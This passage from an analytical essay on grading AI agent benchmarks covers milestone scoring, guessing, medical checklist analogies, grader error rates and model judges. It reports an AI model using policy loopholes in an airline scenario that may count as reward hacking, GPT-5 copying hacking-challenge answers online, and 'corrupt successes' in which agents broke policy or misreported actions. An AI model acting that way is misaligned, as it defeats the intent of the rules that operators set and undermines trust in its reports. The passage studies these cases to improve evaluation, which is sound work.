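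The second reason has become weaker. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues sent each entire trajectory to GPT-5.6 Sol in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots. In 94.1% of cases, the model agreed with the human annotators about whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 95.6% for a second human. A subgoal counts if any step in the trajectory completes it, so no subgoal blocks another. This approach worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, while others such as Claude and Gemini returned errors for requests this large. But grading short segments doesn't require blocking either. A grader could check every unfinished milestone in each segment, record when each one happened, and check the order afterwards where it matters.

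Blocking also affects what we can conclude from the AndroidLens results. The best agent completed 12.7% of the tasks and had an average progress score of 50.5%. Progress fell as tasks got longer, and Cao and colleagues conclude that agents typically complete only the initial milestones. They may well be right, but on an ordered list the grader can credit a milestone only if the agent has completed all the earlier ones. An agent that missed the second of ten milestones and completed the other nine could therefore get the same score as an agent that stopped after the first.

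## Steps that can be guessed or skipped

Even when a list has the right milestones in the right order, an agent can fail an earlier one and still complete a later one. It may guess a result it was supposed to work out, or it may already know enough to skip the earlier step. Højmark and colleagues say that these later milestones depend only weakly on the earlier ones.

For a task with two milestones, the second of which completes the task, the success rate is

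$$P(M_2) = P(M_2\mid M_1)\,P(M_1) + P(M_2\mid \text{not } M_1)\,\big(1-P(M_1)\big)$$

The first term covers trials that pass both milestones, and the second covers trials that fail the first milestone and finish anyway. A product estimate includes only the first term, so it is too low whenever the second is above zero.

### A guess among twelve answers

One task that Højmark and colleagues used had a step with 12 possible answers, only one correct, so an agent that had failed everything before that step could still get it right one time in 12. The table uses this chance for the second term. The other probabilities are invented. The agent is assumed to finish 90% of the time after passing the first milestone, and its chance of passing that milestone varies by row.

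| Passes first milestone | Product estimate | True success rate | True rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 82% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 27% | 33% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 8.4% | 93.5 |

Guessing has little effect on the product estimate for an agent that usually passes the first milestone. As passes become rarer, the estimate falls towards zero, but the true rate levels off near one in 12. The error is therefore largest on the hardest tasks, as it was with the earlier hypothetical of an unlisted shortcut.

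The missing term is easy to measure in a case like this if evaluators let trials continue after a failed milestone. An agent that passes the first milestone 1% of the time would fail it in about 99 of 100 trials, and evaluators could use those trials to estimate the term with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Longer lists of milestones are harder because each combination of earlier passes and failures can have its own conditional rate, so a full calculation with four milestones needs up to 15 rates instead of four.

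Guessing also gets easier with each try if the agent remembers its wrong answers. Its chance is 1/12 on the first try, 1/11 on the second and 1/10 on the third, and it is certain to succeed by the twelfth. But if an evaluator runs ten separate trials that each allow one guess, there is a 42% chance that all ten will fail.

An agent that crosses off wrong answers violates the transport assumption behind the risk calculations of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. Under their assumptions, if every failure sends an agent back to the start, ten failures at each of four milestones can establish with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same failures support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

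A lucky guess at an early milestone can make the product estimate too high. Suppose an agent works out the first answer in 10% of trials and guesses among 12 options in the rest, so it passes the first milestone 17.5% of the time. Suppose also that the second step needs the work behind the answer, so trials that passed by luck never finish, while those where the agent worked out the answer finish 80% of the time. The true success rate is 8%. An evaluator who starts the second stage from a reference solution would measure 80% there and get a product of 14%. Starting states sampled from the agent's own passes would include the lucky ones, and the product would be 8% on average.

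Guessing can also raise progress scores. If a task has ten yes/no milestones and the grader credits each one independently, an agent that guesses at random averages 50%. Under the predecessor rule from the previous section, the same agent averages about 10%, because it gets no credit for any milestone after its first wrong guess.

### Whether a lucky success counts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) strictly defines a valid task as one that an agent should succeed at if and only if the agent has the capability the task is meant to test. By this standard, a step that an agent can guess one time in 12 is a flaw in the task, and successes from guessing are errors. Højmark and colleagues focus instead on use outside a test, where they argue that people mostly care about whether the agent completes the task and not about the exact steps.

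Most of the disagreement goes away once the evaluator specifies what the number is for. If the evaluator wants to know how often a result will occur, a lucky success counts, because an agent that correctly guesses which of 12 servers holds a secret file still gets the file. Lucky successes shouldn't count when the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can do the work, so for that purpose the product estimate of 0.9% in the table's 1% row is a better answer than the true success rate of 9.2%.

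Even a forecast of results should count lucky guesses only if guessing would also work in real use. A real attacker would have the same odds of guessing the right server among twelve on a real network, but wouldn't be given a list of twelve options that an evaluator wrote to make grading easier. A wrong guess may also have worse consequences outside the test, such as a locked account, and a grader that checks only the answer would miss that.

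### Making guesses rarer or subtracting them

A larger answer space makes lucky guesses less common. If the step in the table had 1,000 equally plausible answers instead of 12, an agent with a 1% chance of passing the first milestone would have a true success rate of about 1.0%, close to the product estimate of 0.9%. However, a grader that accepts free-form answers has to recognise every correct way of writing them, and some real decisions have only a few options. Partial knowledge also makes guessing easier, because an agent that can rule out 990 of the 1,000 answers has only ten left to guess from.

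Evaluators can instead keep the small answer space and subtract a chance baseline. If a share q of trials reach the answer properly, and the rest guess correctly with probability g, the observed success rate is q + (1 − q)g. Solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{\text{observed rate} - g}{1-g}$$

With an observed rate of 33% and g = 1/12, q is about 27%. If the agent can rule out half of the answers before guessing, g rises to 1/6 and q falls to about 19%. The correction also works poorly when successes are rare. In the 1% row, the expected observed rate exceeds the 8.3% chance baseline by less than one percentage point, while the standard error over 100 trials is almost three points.

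Item response theory, a family of statistical models for analysing tests, can estimate the guessing rate from the results. In its three-parameter model, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the *guessing parameter*, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability succeeds. If c is 1/12, an agent whose ability exactly matches the difficulty succeeds 54% of the time instead of 50%. Estimating c requires results from many test-takers, including weak ones, and a benchmark with results from a dozen models may not have enough. The formula also treats guessing as a property of the question, although one agent may always guess when stuck and another may say that it doesn't know.

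#### Asking for evidence of work

School examiners faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and their rules differ. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), the marking instructions for a national exam, gives no mark for a correct answer without working unless the instructions say otherwise. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), from an English exam board, gives full marks for a correct final answer without working unless the scheme requires working, as in a question that asks for a proof. Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980* describes a compromise, the marking code "not from wrong working", which lets examiners refuse a correct answer when the student's working shows that it came from a mistake.

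In the Scottish exceptions, the marks given for an answer without working depend on the question. When a question asks for a quadratic expression in a particular form, the correct expression alone earns two of the three marks, and a candidate who then multiplies it out as a check earns the third. When a question asks for the coordinates of a point in space, the correct answer alone earns both marks. This may be because three correct coordinates would be hard to guess.

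Evidence of an agent's work could be a written explanation or a record of its actions. The record is usually better evidence, because an agent can guess an answer and then invent an explanation. But a rule that the agent must have opened a certain file can reject valid solutions that don't use that file.

#### Marking the work after a mistake

Examiners also assess steps separately by giving *follow-through marks*, which credit correct work that builds on an earlier wrong answer. In one of AQA's examples, a student has to calculate a grid of numbers and multiply it by another grid. A student who gets the first grid wrong but multiplies it correctly scores two marks out of three. So does a student who gets the first grid right but makes a slip in the multiplication.

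The work after an error has to remain a fair test. Qualifications Scotland tells markers to keep marking after an error, but to award marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as intended. In one of its examples, a candidate copies x² − 4x + 3 = 0 as x − 4x + 3 = 0. This turns a quadratic equation into a much easier one, so the candidate gets no mark for solving it.

A grader for agents could do the same with calculations. Suppose the first answer should be 5, the agent submits 8, and the next step is to double it. The grader would give follow-through credit for 16. If the agent submits 10 instead, its second answer is correct but doesn't follow from its first. It may have guessed, or it may have noticed the mistake and not resubmitted the first answer.

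Follow-through marking makes a progress score fairer to an agent that makes one early mistake, and it shows whether the agent can do the second step. It works only where the grader can compute the right continuation from any wrong answer, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for most programming or research. It does not change the success rate, since 16 is still the wrong final answer. AQA likewise withholds full marks from such answers, unless the question is split into parts and the error was in an earlier part.

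### Steps that a capable agent doesn't need

The formula for guessed steps also applies to skipped steps, though skipping depends little on luck. Suppose a milestone requires an agent to look up the boiling point of ethanol. An agent that already knows it can go straight to the calculation, and it finishes the task 90% of the time with or without the lookup. If it looks the number up in only 30% of trials, the product estimate is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, but the true success rate is 90%.

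Whether a step is necessary can therefore depend on the agent. An agent that doesn't know the number needs the lookup. A newer model that already knows the number would skip the lookup more often, and could receive a lower progress score and product estimate than the model it replaced.

Medical educators have argued about this for decades in the case of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations, many with an actor playing a patient, and an examiner scores them on a checklist of steps, an overall rating or both. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported that, at two psychiatry stations, experienced doctors scored lower than trainees on checklists but not on overall ratings.

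The usual explanation is that experts need fewer steps. In the 2008 essay *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley argues that experts reach a diagnosis sooner and so leave items unticked. She describes two students who ask a patient with a headache about nausea and vision changes. One asks because something the patient said suggests migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get the same credit, although a doctor watching them could see the difference.

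Direct evidence for the explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. For *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed 14 students on clinical placements, 14 family-practice residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians, each in two 15-minute interviews, and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the family physicians'. The family physicians seemed to organise their interviews differently, but the groups differed significantly only in their pattern of using summary statements.

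#### What experts leave out

A later study of a physical procedure found a similar drop. Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, had 23 people, from students to senior doctors, insert a breathing tube into a mannequin of a newborn. Four raters watched recordings and scored each attempt on a checklist with a maximum of 18 points:

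| Successful intubations of real patients | Average checklist score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| 1–29 | 10.0 |
| 30–100 | 13.8 |
| More than 100 | 10.5 |

The most experienced group did well on overall ratings. Johnston and colleagues suggest that experts assess a situation quickly and skip parts of the preparation. With 23 people in four groups, a few individuals could have produced the drop. The researchers also see a risk in skipping these steps, because an expert who does so may not be ready if the procedure turns out to be difficult. Likewise, an agent that skips a step may succeed often on ordinary cases but much less often on rare hard ones.

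*Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies* shows more clearly which steps experts skip. It compared 11 experts with seven novices. Five experts and five novices took the patient's temperature, and four experts and five novices examined the skin. But seven experts and no novices asked about the patient's medications. The experts did most of the 14 common steps at least as often as the novices.

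The researchers dropped the temperature and skin items from their final scoring list because experts did not outperform novices on them. This is a reasonable way to find items that don't track expertise, but it also helps ensure that experts score higher on the list, so the final scores are not independent evidence that the list works.

#### Replies from later studies

In 2019, Wood and Pugh challenged what they call a doctrine by analysing 27 stations from three rounds of an exam taken by internal-medicine residents in their first four years of training. At just one station, overall ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This evidence is much broader than two psychiatry stations, but all the candidates were still in training. Few residents would have reached the level of experience at which Johnston and colleagues saw the drop.

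A 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues also found more support for checklists than earlier work had suggested. According to Sherbino, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, it covered 45 studies with 1,819 learners, and the correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was 0.76. The review excluded studies that used actors as patients, and 44 of the 45 studies assessed technical skills. It therefore provides little evidence about interviews, where a good doctor can often choose what to ask.

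The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Chumley thinks checklists are ideal for work with one best way, such as starting an intravenous line. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* fits this view. Median checklist scores for heart ultrasound rose from 110 for interns to 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. But intubation is also a technical procedure, and the most experienced group scored lower there.

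#### Keeping the steps that matter

Overall ratings avoid penalising people for skipped steps, but they depend more on the rater's judgement, and *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that they are open to bias. A shorter checklist can keep the scoring objective. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with lists of about 20 items for six patient cases. Four clinicians picked the items that helped distinguish competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared the short and long lists using the results of 155 final-year students.

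The short lists separated strong students from weak ones better, with an average item discrimination of 0.42 compared with 0.28. The actors also filled them in more accurately. These results suggest that many steps on a thorough list add more noise than information. Every candidate was a student, so the study doesn't show that the short lists would have been fairer to experienced doctors.

Evaluators can also keep every step and give the important ones more weight. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year exam with and without such weights. With the weights, 88.9% of candidates met the standard, compared with 89.7% without them. But eight candidates got a different result, which the researchers estimate was about 30% of those near the borderline. An evaluator who checks only average scores could easily miss this effect.

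Neither approach produces a list that suits everyone. *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians* suggests separate checklists for doctors learning a procedure and those who have practised it for years, because experienced doctors may omit steps that have no known effect on safety. Similarly, milestones written by watching one generation of models may need revising for the next.

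## Unforeseen solutions and unrecognised work

Evaluators can plan for steps that an agent might guess or skip, but not for a method that nobody thought of. In the "marathon pace" task, about running to the Moon, the obvious first step is to find Eliud Kipchoge's speed in kilometres per hour. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent can also use marathons per hour. The Moon at its closest is about 8,400 marathons away, and Kipchoge runs about half a marathon an hour, so he would need about 17,000 hours. This answer is correct, but a grader that checks for a speed of about 21 km/h will mark the milestone as failed.

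A grader can also miss a milestone that the agent reached. An agent might write one short program for the whole calculation and print only the final number, so the speed never appears where the grader checks for it. It might submit "20.9 km/h" to a grader that accepts only a bare number, or find the speed but not submit it.

The marathons-per-hour method is an *unforeseen solution*, because it never reaches the listed milestone. The other cases are *unrecognised work*. Both produce false negatives, but they need different fixes. For unrecognised work, the evaluator can keep the milestone list and either improve the grader or tell the agent more clearly what to submit. Clearer instructions help with an unforeseen solution only by pushing the agent back to the listed route.

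An evaluator can correct a product estimate for unrecognised work by rereading a sample of trials to find out how often the grader misses a completed milestone, but can't correct it for an unforeseen solution until someone has seen that solution.

Grading only the outcome doesn't remove either problem. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop. In one, an agent changed the Chrome browser's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the menus, and the test script marked the task as failed. In another, an agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepts only "Mount Hua.jpg", "Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

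### The airline ticket

In these examples, few people would dispute that the agent did the job, but a case from November 2025 is harder to judge. The benchmark τ²-bench tests agents as customer-service workers who must follow a company's written policy while a language model plays the customer. In one scenario, a customer wants to move a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response under the test is to refuse.

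In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to help a customer whose cabin did not allow flight changes. The policy let every passenger change cabin, and it let passengers in the other cabins change flights. The model upgraded the customer first and then moved the flight, which the test counted as a failure.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says that it was not anticipated in the benchmark's design. The company adds that finding clever ways around intended constraints could, in other contexts, count as *reward hacking*, where a model games its rules or objectives.

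Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, is more critical, describing the upgrade as a loophole that conflicts with the policy's apparent intent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The model found both loopholes without being told to look for them. Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour, because the model's reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer with a death in the family.

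Using the loopholes lowered the model's score. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out any path to a modification, not only a direct one, the model stopped using them.

### The letter of a task and its purpose

The two documents agree on what the model did but disagree on what makes a solution valid. Read literally, the policy supports the model's solution, because it allowed each step.

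Whether the upgrade also fits the policy's purpose depends on what that purpose is. An airline might restrict its cheapest tickets so that people who want flexibility pay more. A customer who buys an upgrade and then changes flights has paid for that flexibility. But if the airline wants nobody to change a flight booked in basic economy, the upgrade defeats the rule. Anthropic also mentions a version in which the agent moves the customer back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline refunds the upgrade, this is hard to defend under either purpose, since the customer pays nothing extra for a change the rule forbids.

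General tests of validity give different results for the upgrade. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The customer would, but the airline, which wrote the policy, might not. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that a grader should check exactly what the task states. The upgrade is valid by that standard because the written policy did not rule it out.

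Evaluators who apply scoring rules literally can also accept solutions that shouldn't count. The US standards agency NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. Nobody had planned for that route either, but a copied answer is weak evidence that the model can break into a computer.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by writing the purpose into the task, as Anthropic did when it reworded the policy. The result of that change suggests that the original test partly measured whether the model guessed an unwritten intention. Customer-service staff need that skill all the time, but a test of it needs an intention that people agree on. In its guide to agent evaluation, Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The airline scenario doesn't seem to meet this standard, since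 Anthropic's own documents describe the solution so differently. Even the guide calls the upgrade both a loophole and a better solution for the user.

A grader can penalise agents for following instructions exactly. The same guide describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to optimise until they reached a stated score. The grader required them to exceed that score, so models that stopped there, as instructed, did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

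#### What the corrections changed

Anthropic also made a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline section:

| Model | Original | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 points |

The table shows how grading faults can distort a comparison. On the original version, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied and Opus 4.1 was seven points behind. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 was ten points ahead and the other two were about equal. The corrections fixed other faults as well as the loopholes, so the table doesn't show how much the loopholes alone lowered scores. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

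The airline tasks in the original τ-bench, which preceded τ²-bench, also had such faults. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and the leaderboard offers a version without those tasks. In some of the removed tasks, the answer key required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

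Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised its airline, retail and telecom tasks. In its announcement of the new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra credits an audit by Amazon and corrections from Anthropic, among others.

### How often graders reject valid work

To measure how often this happens, Dong and colleagues audited 150 trials that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures. They used published records with screenshots instead of running agents themselves, and decided for each trial whether the agent had failed, the grader had rejected a valid solution, or the task was broken.

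Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed all 150 trials. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' verdicts, then reviewed 104 of the trials, including every one the models disagreed on.

The reviewers found 16 valid solutions among the 150 failures, or 10.7%. Another seven trials (4.7%) failed because their tasks were broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The reviewers could not classify five more trials because the records did not contain enough evidence.

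| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed trials | Valid solutions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | answer text, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 10–42% |
| OSWorld | final state of the computer | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 7–25% |
| VisualWebArena | as WebArena, plus images | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | database records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | answer text | 23 | 0 | 0–14% |
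| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7–17% |

The ranges for the separate benchmarks are wide, so their order in the table may be partly due to chance. WorkArena's grader rejected no valid work in 24 trials, which is weak evidence that it is better than the others. A grader that rejected valid work at the average rate of 10.7% would have no such rejections in 24 trials about 7% of the time.

The result also depends on who judges the trials and what evidence they see. On the 104 trials that everyone reviewed, the share of failures that each reviewer attributed to the grader or the task ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The true rate could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than the headline figure. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 valid solutions instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

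Cui and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. The test scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, leaving about 159 failures. Two annotators reviewed these failures. One judged 37 of them to be valid solutions and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. The scripts therefore wrongly failed 21% of the runs they rejected if only those 34 count, or 24% if one annotator's acceptance is enough.

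The annotators also checked every run that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. All the errors therefore lowered the score. Counting the 34 solutions raises Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 55.9% to about 65.4%.

These are mostly errors in outcome grading, where scripts check an answer or the final state of a computer or website and usually ignore intermediate steps. The audits show that outcome grading also misses valid solutions, but they do not measure how often milestone grading does. Milestone graders may miss them more often, because they have more checks that could be wrong and because the test may reject new routes by design, as with DynamicMCPBench's recorded tool results.

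This matters for the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who used outcome grading to count the successes that ordered grading missed. If the outcome grader also rejected some valid answers, they undercounted those successes. The undercount may have been small, because their tasks ended in short answers that are fairly easy to check.

### From wrong verdicts to score points

An error rate of 10.7% among failures doesn't mean that a score is 10.7 points too low. If p is the reported pass rate and w is the share of failures that were valid solutions, then

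$$\text{corrected pass rate} = p + w(1-p)$$

When w is 10.7%, a reported pass rate of 50% is about 5 points too low, while a reported rate of 90% is about 1 point too low.

This calculation assumes that w is the same for weak and strong agents, which is unlikely. As an agent improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the faulty graders stay in the benchmark and account for a growing share of its failures. Suppose that a grader rejects every correct solution on one task in ten and works properly on the rest, and that the agent is equally good at both kinds of task:

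| True success rate | Reported success rate | Points lost | Share of failures that are valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 5 | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 8 | 29% |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 100% |

If an evaluator measured w on a middling agent and applied it to the best one, they would correct the reported 90% by about one point instead of the ten points needed.

The OSWorld-Verified results fit this pattern. Cui and colleagues also tested a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which passed 22.4% of the tasks. They don't report how many of its failures were valid solutions, but their accuracy figures for automatic judges imply roughly 7–11%, compared with 21% for Sonnet 4.5.

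### CORE-Bench

Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench are a more extreme example. In this benchmark, agents must use the code and data from a scientific paper to reproduce specific results. In late 2025, Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model.

In its evaluation guide, Anthropic attributes the rise to bug fixes and a less constrained *scaffold*, the software that prompts a model and lets it act. The guide describes the grading bugs in more detail, so a reader might conclude that grading was most of the problem. One grader, for example, rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

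*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, separates the effect of the scaffold from that of grading errors. Switching from their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and fixing the grading raised it to 95%. The scaffold therefore accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

The grading repairs were still large, covering nine tasks. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight by hand and accepted them all, and they dropped the ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The agent had been failing 22% of the tasks, and the repairs removed about three quarters of those failures.

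Some of the errors came from a grading method meant to be fair. The developers had run every task three times and calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval shrank to a single point, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences and left that work unrecognised. In other tasks, Opus 4.5 used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the developers had expected, which was closer to an unforeseen solution.

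The developers did not notice these problems when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. They conclude that many grading errors appear only once agents are capable enough, and that people should check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand.

The scaffold may also have restricted how the agent could solve the tasks. The developers suggest that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. They are unsure, and another hypothesis of theirs is that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. With the older Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent outperformed Claude Code by almost ten points.

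Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, developers hope the model will fail every trial, so they may have less reason to look for a fault. A product estimate would not reveal the problem if it relied on a grader with the same fault.

### Letting a model or a person judge

An evaluator can't list every valid solution in advance, but a language model or a person can assess an unexpected one afterwards. Model judges are much cheaper than human ones, so several groups have measured how often the models are wrong.

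Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier for tasks on the web. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task description alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria against those screenshots, which override the agent's own account.
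4. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.
5. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Because the final decision is separate, an agent can take an unexpected path and still succeed. The researchers compared the verdicts of this judge and two older ones with human verdicts on two sets of trials. A wrong pass is a trial that the judge passed but people marked as a failure, and a wrong fail is the reverse.

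| Judge | Model it uses | Wrong passes, 140 trials | Wrong fails, 140 trials | Wrong passes, 106 trials | Wrong fails, 106 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

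The Universal Verifier rarely passed a bad trial, but it failed almost a third of the good ones. A newer model also made the two older judges stricter. They passed fewer bad trials but failed more good ones, so a stronger model alone did not stop the judges from rejecting valid solutions.

Some of the runs counted as wrongly failed may reflect human mistakes. When the researchers showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning for the smaller set, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after annotators read about a problem they had missed. Some may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Before seeing the reasoning, annotators agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with the verifier.

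Model judges can recreate the problem they are supposed to solve. Rosset and colleagues found that models often write "phantom criteria", requirements not stated in the task, which work like unnecessary milestones. They estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of their judge's improvement.

#### Grading what a model can't solve

Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is often easier than doing it, which counters the objection that a model judge may not be able to grade a task it can't do. For example, an agent buying a book online has to find the right shop page, place an order and pay, but a judge only has to look at the order history.

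In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the agent and the judge. As the agent, it completed 55.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks according to the benchmark's scripts. As the judge, it agreed with the scripts 83.1% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the scripts 55.9% of the time.

The comparison with human verdicts is more informative. The judge agreed with people on 92.9% of the runs, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on about 65%. Faults in the scripts had caused almost ten percentage points of the judge's apparent error. The published figures also imply that it correctly failed about 89% of the runs that people considered failures. The same model had attempted the tasks in those runs, so it could often identify its own failures.

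This is good evidence against the objection for desktop tasks, where a judge can inspect the result. Cui and colleagues let their judge run commands and operate the computer, and without those tools its agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. The objection is more serious when inspecting the result may not reveal whether it is correct. A mathematical proof may have a gap that only a good mathematician would notice, and a program may pass every available test but fail on a rare input.

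The objection also matters more for the most capable agents. Rosset and colleagues' human-labelled trials came from Fara-7B, a small model, and their best judge used the much larger GPT-5.2. Error rates may therefore be higher for a judge that grades an agent as capable as itself. Dong and colleagues recommend a judge more capable than the agent under test, but developers testing their strongest model may not have one.

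#### When people should check

People can judge instead, but they are expensive and also disagree. Dong and colleagues had people focus mainly on trials where two model judges disagreed, and check a sample of the trials where the models agreed. The sample is necessary because two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic also recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, which gives evaluators another group of trials to check by hand.

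How much checking a score needs depends on how common success is. If a judge with the Universal Verifier's error rates had reviewed the 159 Sonnet 4.5 attempts that the scripts marked as failures, it would have accepted about 23 of the 34 valid solutions and between one and ten of the 125 real failures. This would have raised the success rate from 55.9% to 63–65%, much closer to the human figure of 65.4%.

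The same judge would be unreliable for a rare capability. If an agent succeeds in 1% of trials, the judge would report a success rate between 1.7% and 8.6%, because most of its passes would be mistakes. Evaluators could catch these mistakes with little work by having people check every pass, since 100 trials would produce only about two to nine. But the judge would also miss almost a third of the real successes, and someone would have to read through the trials it marked as failures to find them.

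## When the route matters and when partial credit overstates

Outcome grading avoids many of the errors that fixed milestones cause, but it can pass an agent that reached the right result by unacceptable means. For example, a customer-service agent might pay a correct refund without checking the customer's identity, and the company's database would look the same as if the agent had checked.

### Right endings reached the wrong way

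Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*: the agent reaches the correct final state but violates the required procedure along the way. To measure how often it happens, they had three models attempt the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench four times each. A trial counted as a clean success only if it ended correctly and passed six checks:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
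- What it told the customer about the policy was true.
- It had done what it said it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each check is scored 0 or 1, and the researchers multiply them, so a single violation cancels the success.

| Model | Tasks | Reported success | Clean success | Corrupt share of successes |
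|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral scored seven points higher than Kimi under outcome grading but eleven points lower once violations counted.

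GPT-5 judged all the trials, including its own. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes it reported on the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model. They did not do the same review for the successes GPT-5 had cleared, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

A bigger problem with the 27–78% range is that the six checks count an invented price and an unanswered question the same. On the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 24–35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements to the customer, which can be serious but would not be caught by a list of milestones. The six checks also allow an agent to take any route that breaks no rule. The study is therefore strong evidence for checking an agent's conduct, but much weaker evidence for requiring a fixed sequence of steps.

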